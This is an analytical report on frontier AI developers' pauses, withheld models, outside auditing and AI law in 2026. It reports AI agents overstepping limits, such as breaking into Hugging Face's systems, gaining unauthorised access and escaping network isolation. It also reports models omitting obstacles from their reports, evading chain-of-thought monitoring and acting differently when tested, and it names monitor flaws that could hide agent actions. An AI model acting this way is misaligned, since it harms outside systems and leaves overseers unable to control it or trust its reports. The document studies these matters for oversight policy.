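OpenAI had already begun restricting its research when it said Astra might be Critical. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

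For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. The company attributed these pauses mainly to the incident, and it had not yet rated any model Critical when the pauses began.

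OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the weakness was in its internal testing, which a threshold for public release does not cover. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools.

Another incident, on September 20, led to another pause. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that a model in training got limited internet access despite OpenAI's network isolation. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In its November 30 statement, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", for which it gave no figure, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

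OpenAI also made it faster to stop an individual task. Under a procedure it described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. By November, OpenAI had built Control Room, a central system that can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of receiving the command, though staff may still need much longer to decide whether to give it. The alert procedure is clearer than OpenAI's competitor clause and its broad judgements about safeguards in putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. However, it applies to a particular activity, not to a model's development as a whole.

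Anthropic's pauses had similar causes. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In all four, the models were running without their cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes.

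According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) in Fortune described this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which suggests a broader halt than Axios' account supports. OODA Loop reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, while some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

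Reports differ on whether external evaluations had resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says Anthropic was lifting the pause, but Gizmodo found no date for lifting it in the company's post. Both could be right if Anthropic was readmitting testers gradually under its new rules.

Suspending external evaluations prevents another test from going wrong, but it also leaves Anthropic more dependent on its own checks. The company later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed that its models had such serious alignment problems. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve without going beyond its instructions.

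### Models withheld and training postponed

A developer can also withhold a finished model because of an alignment test. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI had pulled the upcoming release of GPT-6.1. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

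Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The later failure of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good results for one version are weak evidence about the next, even when the two are made only weeks apart.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The smaller model of that generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, seems to have reached customers, because Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that a later model kept Sol's prices.

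In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It also began moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy.

In November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the most expensive stage, in which a model develops its basic abilities from a large body of data.

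According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require stronger alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of the lost time.

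### What had resumed by December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The Critical rating was therefore no longer limited to OpenAI's most powerful models. Sol is meant for everyday work and costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

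The cheaper model also outperformed the one that had first reached the threshold. In an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choosing on the target in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, neither new model could attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

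Infobae reports that OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions on risky requests. It accepted that this would block some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. So in November the Critical rating led OpenAI to make its product less useful, but not to halt.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Under the framework, this means the model helps the company's researchers about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework requires only stronger security controls at that level, but OpenAI also assessed the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research systems before using the model more widely inside the company.

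Some safety results worsened. When reporting on their work, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He sees no plan from the company to fix this and expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. He may be too pessimistic, since monitors can also examine a model's actions, but the finding weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it let work on Astra continue in August.

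The table sorts the main cases by what prompted them. In each case, the developer judged its own model or decided for itself how to respond.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing | – | Release with stronger protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Nothing | – | Release with High safeguards |
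| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Nothing | – | Release with High safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Internal work that fell short of new security requirements | Varied by activity | Release from September 3, with limited cyber access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | No halt announced | – | Release with tighter cyber restrictions |
| **Incident** | | | |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted August 28 |
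| Anthropic, August 2026 | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Most reinforcement learning resumed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Work resumed |
| **Alignment test** | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | No end date announced | GPT-6.2 Astra released seven weeks later |
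| **Developer's wider safety concerns** | | | |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Public release | No end date announced | Staff moved to security work |
| Anthropic's next flagship, November 2026 | Pre-training | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

No developer in these cases withdrew a released model because it had crossed a threshold. Claude Fable 5 was suspended, but under US export rules.

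### How much of the experts' doubt remains

OpenAI suspended its most advanced training without knowing what its rivals were doing, and it withheld a model it had planned to sell. The experts who doubted that a company under competitive pressure would halt were therefore wrong if they meant that it would never stop valuable work. But none of these cases tests the survey's intolerable risk threshold, because no third party had set the limit.

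The game between two developers helps explain why incidents interrupted more training than thresholds did. In the game, halting becomes more attractive to a developer when it expects more harm to itself, and incidents raise that expectation. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers, and a model that escapes its restrictions could also damage the developer's own systems. A threshold for biological weapons concerns harm that would fall mostly on other people, so a developer has less to gain for itself by stopping.

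These motives can't be fully separated in the Astra case, because OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when the company was already improving its security. It might have paused less work if Astra had crossed the threshold at a quieter time.

The pauses were also short. The 11-day pause took up about a seventh of the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a real loss in a close race but much less than a company would risk by stopping indefinitely. In every threshold case, the developer soon concluded that its safeguards were adequate. No developer had to decide what to do with a dangerous model that nobody knew how to make safe, the situation in which respondents to the threshold survey gave a pause only moderate support. GPT-6.1 Astra probably came closest to this situation, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra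 while it held the newer model back.

The record may also leave out thresholds that a model crossed without its developer noticing. Anthropic's audits missed serious alignment problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that behaves differently in tests could appear to be below a threshold or to need fewer safeguards than it does.

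Developers can also avoid a halt by changing their thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its framework tracks and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research category with no High or Critical threshold. It announced both changes and gave reasons for them. For persuasion, it argued that other policies were more suitable and that the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Even so, a later model could be much more persuasive without triggering a halt under the framework. A list of halts would not show OpenAI's change to its framework, Anthropic's decision not to apply CB-2 literally, or Anthropic's removal in February 2026 of its broader promise to pause.

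Outsiders mostly learn about pauses from company announcements. Developers have good reason to publicise a pause because it makes them look responsible, but much less reason to publicise a decision to continue despite doubts. Nearly all the cases here also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how other developers would behave.

A company can also withhold a model from the public while still benefiting from it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays Axios interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models in-house and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not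 eliminate the risk.

A developer would give up more by stopping the training of more advanced models than by keeping a finished one in-house. Anthropic's delay should provide some evidence of how long a developer will accept this, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by January.

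## Who should judge whether a threshold has been crossed?

OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic decided not to apply its CB-2 threshold literally. Both companies held most of the evidence, and both stood to lose money by reaching a stricter verdict. Respondents to the 2024 threshold survey wanted outsiders to be able to check these decisions. In 2026 both companies began giving outside evaluators access to models, records and staff, but each developer still decided what to do about the results.

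### Why a developer's own verdict is weak evidence

A company that finds its model over a threshold pays for the safeguards or the halt that follows. If it wrongly finds the model under the threshold, most of the harm falls on other people. This incentive can distort the result even when staff are honest. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five, and the company repeats the test whenever the result is unwelcome, up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting a clean result (1 − 0.8³). An evaluator who committed beforehand to a single test would keep the chance at 20%. One who ran all three and treated any detection as a warning would cut it to below 1%, but would also raise more false alarms.

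Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a cruder pressure, in which a company pushes its safety team to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a release date. They want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They argue that publishing more would help less than it seems, because many of the relevant details should stay secret and take an expert to interpret. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

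Outside evaluators could also help rival companies trust each other. An evaluator with access to two companies could tell each whether the other had halted, without revealing either company's secrets.

### Four forms of outside evaluation

The simplest approach is to test a finished model before its release. The evaluator needs access through an API (the connection software uses to send requests to a model), preferably with the safety filters off, to see what the model could do if they failed. The evaluator reports on particular abilities, such as whether the model can reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack. The developer then decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release or go ahead. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do much of this work. Brundage and colleagues report that these two bodies found safety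 issues that developers addressed before release.

Such a test comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

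Evaluators can also review the developer's own tests and judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. For this they need the company's internal risk report and, ideally, the data behind it. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Part of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the results to show much about overall risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview.

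A review that relies only on the developer's report can expose a bad argument but will usually miss a false premise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

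An audit of the company's practices covers more than one model. Auditors need release checklists, incident records, logs of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. They can then report whether the company followed its own release procedure, and its board or a regulator can demand changes if it did not. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why a good result for one model may be weak evidence about the company. A developer runs many versions at once, and an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product. A small change to a filter can make an earlier test obsolete. A company might also secure its model weights poorly even if its public service is well protected.

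The most demanding form of evaluation places evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. They can follow a model through training, ask engineers why they made a decision, and look for problems nobody has written down. The company receives a detailed private report, and the public usually gets a shorter one. Management can act on a finding during training, when changing course is easier than after a launch.

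### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

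Most evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Thresholds have the strongest justification for these risks, yet SecureBio had weaker rights than METR. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

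OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI had already tried a small version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They found these in three weeks in a system that OpenAI was relying on for safety, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things that staff miss. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

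On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The published wording seems to support him. Anthropic doesn't give METR everything an employee might see either, but it starts from the access an internal team has, while OpenAI starts from what a particular assessment needs.

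### How much confidence an audit can give

The phrase "independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or three years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
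| AAL-1 | API access to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to elicit, and any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Partial access to models' internals, company records and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
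| AAL-3 | Full access to models and decisions, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, including hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

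They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it combines internal data with interviews but doesn't have access to some parts of the company.

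At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That is reasonable for finding honest mistakes, which account for most of the problems that came to light in 2026. It is a poor assumption for enforcing a binding halt, because a company that could lose its lead by stopping has much more reason to hide a training run. A rule that requires a halt therefore needs stronger checks than one that requires a report.

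Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value in November 2026. The main constraints are the shortage of qualified people and the company's limited willingness to open its systems.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows what an outside judgement can add. The company's two remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold. Its policy measures a doubling in the speed of progress against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

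METR studied the question for about 11 weeks in a separate project that began before its embedded role. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

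The estimate is just below the threshold of 2, and the interval extends well to both sides of it. If we treat the interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is a little under 40%. An evaluator who requires proof that a model has crossed the threshold would conclude that this one hasn't, while one who requires proof that it hasn't would treat it as having crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and CB-1. Benchmark scores are also only a proxy for the "overall capabilities progress" in the policy, and METR's baseline is not quite the one that Anthropic specifies.

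Well-informed people read the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's public report, she thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR, but this is her personal view, and she did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

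Without METR's work, the public would have had only Anthropic's account, but readers still have to take much on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster.

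That concern is fair, because evidence that research has accelerated partly reveals how to accelerate it. This justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, so the company will again issue the formal verdict itself.

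### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The best evidence on this comes from another industry. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly selected half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had technicians repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

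Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers introduced random assignment, the payments and the repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the effect.

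A hypothetical example shows why such a package might work. Suppose an auditor expects $3 million of future business from a developer and thinks an unfavourable report would have a 50% chance of losing it. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an average of $1.5 million. If checks expose one false report in five, the penalty for lying must exceed $7.5 million to outweigh that loss. But if someone other than the developer assigns the auditors, an unfavourable report loses them no future business, so even a small penalty is enough.

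Some AI evaluators already don't charge for their work. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on those companies for access, because an evaluator that can't get into a leading company can't do its main job, and the company decides whether to invite it back. Donations only replace the fee, but assigning evaluators at random would remove this dependence too.

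Other arrangements look more like the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter against such significant commercial ties. Faculty may do excellent work, but an unfavourable report could cost Accenture more than the fee for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would allow such payments at the lower assurance levels, with disclosure and limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

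Auditing reforms like Gujarat's would help in AI too, though probably by less. Gujarat could easily assign auditors at random because it had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, whereas AI has only a handful of leading developers and few organisations able to evaluate them. In Gujarat, a technician could also check an audit by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. A second AI evaluator can rerun a cyberattack test, but has no instrument for deciding whether a model gives "significant help" with a weapon. Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to punish plants that exceeded legal limits. Without that power, more honest reports might have changed much less.

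A realistic compromise would be a central fund and a small pool of accredited evaluators. Developers would pay into the fund in proportion to their size, and an independent body would choose the evaluator for each audit and commission a second team to repeat some of the tests. Even if the evaluators were perfectly independent, the second team would be important because it would show how often two competent evaluators disagree.

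### Statutory audits

Everything described so far at Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This requirement deals with one weakness of the present system, which is that a developer can end an evaluation it finds uncomfortable.

A year is a long time between audits, however. If OpenAI kept up the pace at which it moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, it would release nearly five generations in that time. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring in between. They would also let an audit's conclusions lapse once its assumptions no longer hold.

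Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, focus more on the auditors. Both were still under consideration in September 2026. The original SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers who obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. The original AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct.

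The two approaches complement each other. A duty to be audited creates demand for auditors, but it may also attract firms that sell lenient audits. Registering or licensing auditors helps only if someone checks their work and can remove the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The legal protection in the original SB 813 would have needed particular care, because if a certificate has weak standards but shields a developer from lawsuits, it could be worse than no certificate.

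### Are there enough evaluators, and can they keep secrets?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He is right that six people can't read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces, so a problem may go unreported because they didn't have time to examine it. But a small team with the right to look anywhere can still find serious problems, as the two researchers at OpenAI did, and a company that doesn't know where evaluators will look has to keep all of its records in order.

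More staff would not make up for a lack of methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make precise claims about losing control of their models and nobody has a settled way to test for it. An accountant can check a balance sheet against an existing standard, but an AI evaluator often has to invent the standard first. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is one attempt to address this. The team will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for working against the company and that monitors could detect such plans in a model's reasoning. Because evidence could refute claims like these, they are more useful to an auditor than a general assurance that a model is safe, though failing to refute a claim does not prove it.

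Companies also fear leaks from evaluators, with some reason. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they saw nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Companies usually guard against leaks by keeping confidential material in their own hands. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators used the company's devices, which never left the building. Evaluators can also run tests inside a sealed computing environment, which hides the model's weights from them and the test questions from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

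Developers' security isn't perfect either, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two of them. The more troubling risk is that an evaluation itself goes wrong, as the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 did. Evaluators who ask for a model without its safeguards therefore need to isolate it as well as the developer does.

### How much the public gets to see

Secrecy has left the published reports with little detail. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI 61 pages after the summer pilot, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything important had been removed.

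The terms improved during the autumn. METR can now contest redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo still can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal, because outsiders often first hear in conversations that practice differs from policy. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

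Readers could learn a lot from a standard statement of what evaluators requested but did not receive. Financial auditors already treat an unjustified refusal to provide information as a reason to qualify their opinion, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors do the same. Withholding evidence would then count against the developer instead of leaving the question open.

### What happens after an unfavourable finding

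METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold, but nothing obliged the company to agree, respond by a certain date or stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Publicity puts some pressure on a company, especially one with new shareholders and customers who care about safety. It works best on problems that are easy to fix, such as the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and worst on a finding that would require a long halt.

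Developers could give outside evaluators' findings more weight without waiting for a law. A safety framework could require the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if a named evaluator finds it plausible that it has, until the company publishes evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's internal alert procedure already works on this principle. Extending it to outside evaluators would shift the burden of proof to the company, which has the most evidence, without giving the evaluators general power over it. The developer could still amend the framework or choose a different evaluator, and only a contract or a statute would prevent that.

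## What do current laws require when a threshold is crossed?

Unlike a safety framework, which binds only the company that wrote it and which that company can rewrite, a statute binds every competitor in the same jurisdiction, can be changed only by a legislature, and can carry penalties. A careful developer therefore has less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Yet most of the laws adopted by December 2026 let the developer decide where the threshold is. California can fine a company for breaking its own rules, and New York will be able to do the same from January 1, 2027, but neither state forbids the release of a dangerous model.

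### Three ways to put a threshold into law

A legislature can set the threshold itself, for example by forbidding the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Developers then have no control over the rule, although a court may have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

A law can require each developer to write and publish its own thresholds, and punish a developer that ignores them. This approach uses what developers know about their models, but lets them choose lenient thresholds.

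Finally, a legislature can use a threshold just to decide which companies have to report. The training-compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations mostly work this way. A developer that exceeds one has more duties but doesn't have to stop anything.

A single law can combine these designs. California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue to select companies, then requires those companies to set their own capability thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes figures for deaths and damage, determines which dangers a company's framework has to cover but does not set a legal limit.

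### The European Union

The AI Act's red lines apply to uses of AI. Article 5 prohibits, among other things, some kinds of social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. A company can't make a prohibited practice lawful by adding safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these prohibitions would stop a developer from training or releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

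The EU AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission can apply these rules to a model below the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. Article 55 requires developers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

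Developers that sign the Code of Practice must set the missing limit themselves. Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to specify criteria for accepting each systemic risk, determine whether their model meets those criteria, and then decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. The detailed measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allow them to proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, by adding safeguards or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model, and then assess them again.

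This rule comes closer than any other now in force to the halt that the expert surveys asked about, and it covers development as well as release. But the developer writes and applies the criteria. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by asking for a safety margin and measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on capabilities. The developer must also explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must send the Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market. It doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval of the report.

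The Code is also voluntary, as the research centre CSET points out, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show by other means that it has done so. Breaking the Code isn't itself an offence, so to fine a developer that went ahead despite an unacceptable risk, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, most likely its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

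Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for four months, which is not long to investigate a complicated technical case and impose a fine.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply, and how they review the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. When they release a model, they must publish summaries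 of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The act requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. If a company promises in that framework to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, the once-voluntary promise becomes enforceable. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, seeking up to $1 million for each violation.

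But the act doesn't require any company to make that promise. A company can release a very dangerous model if its own framework permits this, provided that the company publishes the required summaries and doesn't mislead anyone.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

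- by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The act gives no figure for a "material" risk. In the earlier invented example, the model raised the chance of a biological attack from about 1% to 2% a year. Many people would call that increase material, but a developer could argue that an event expected once in 50 years isn't.

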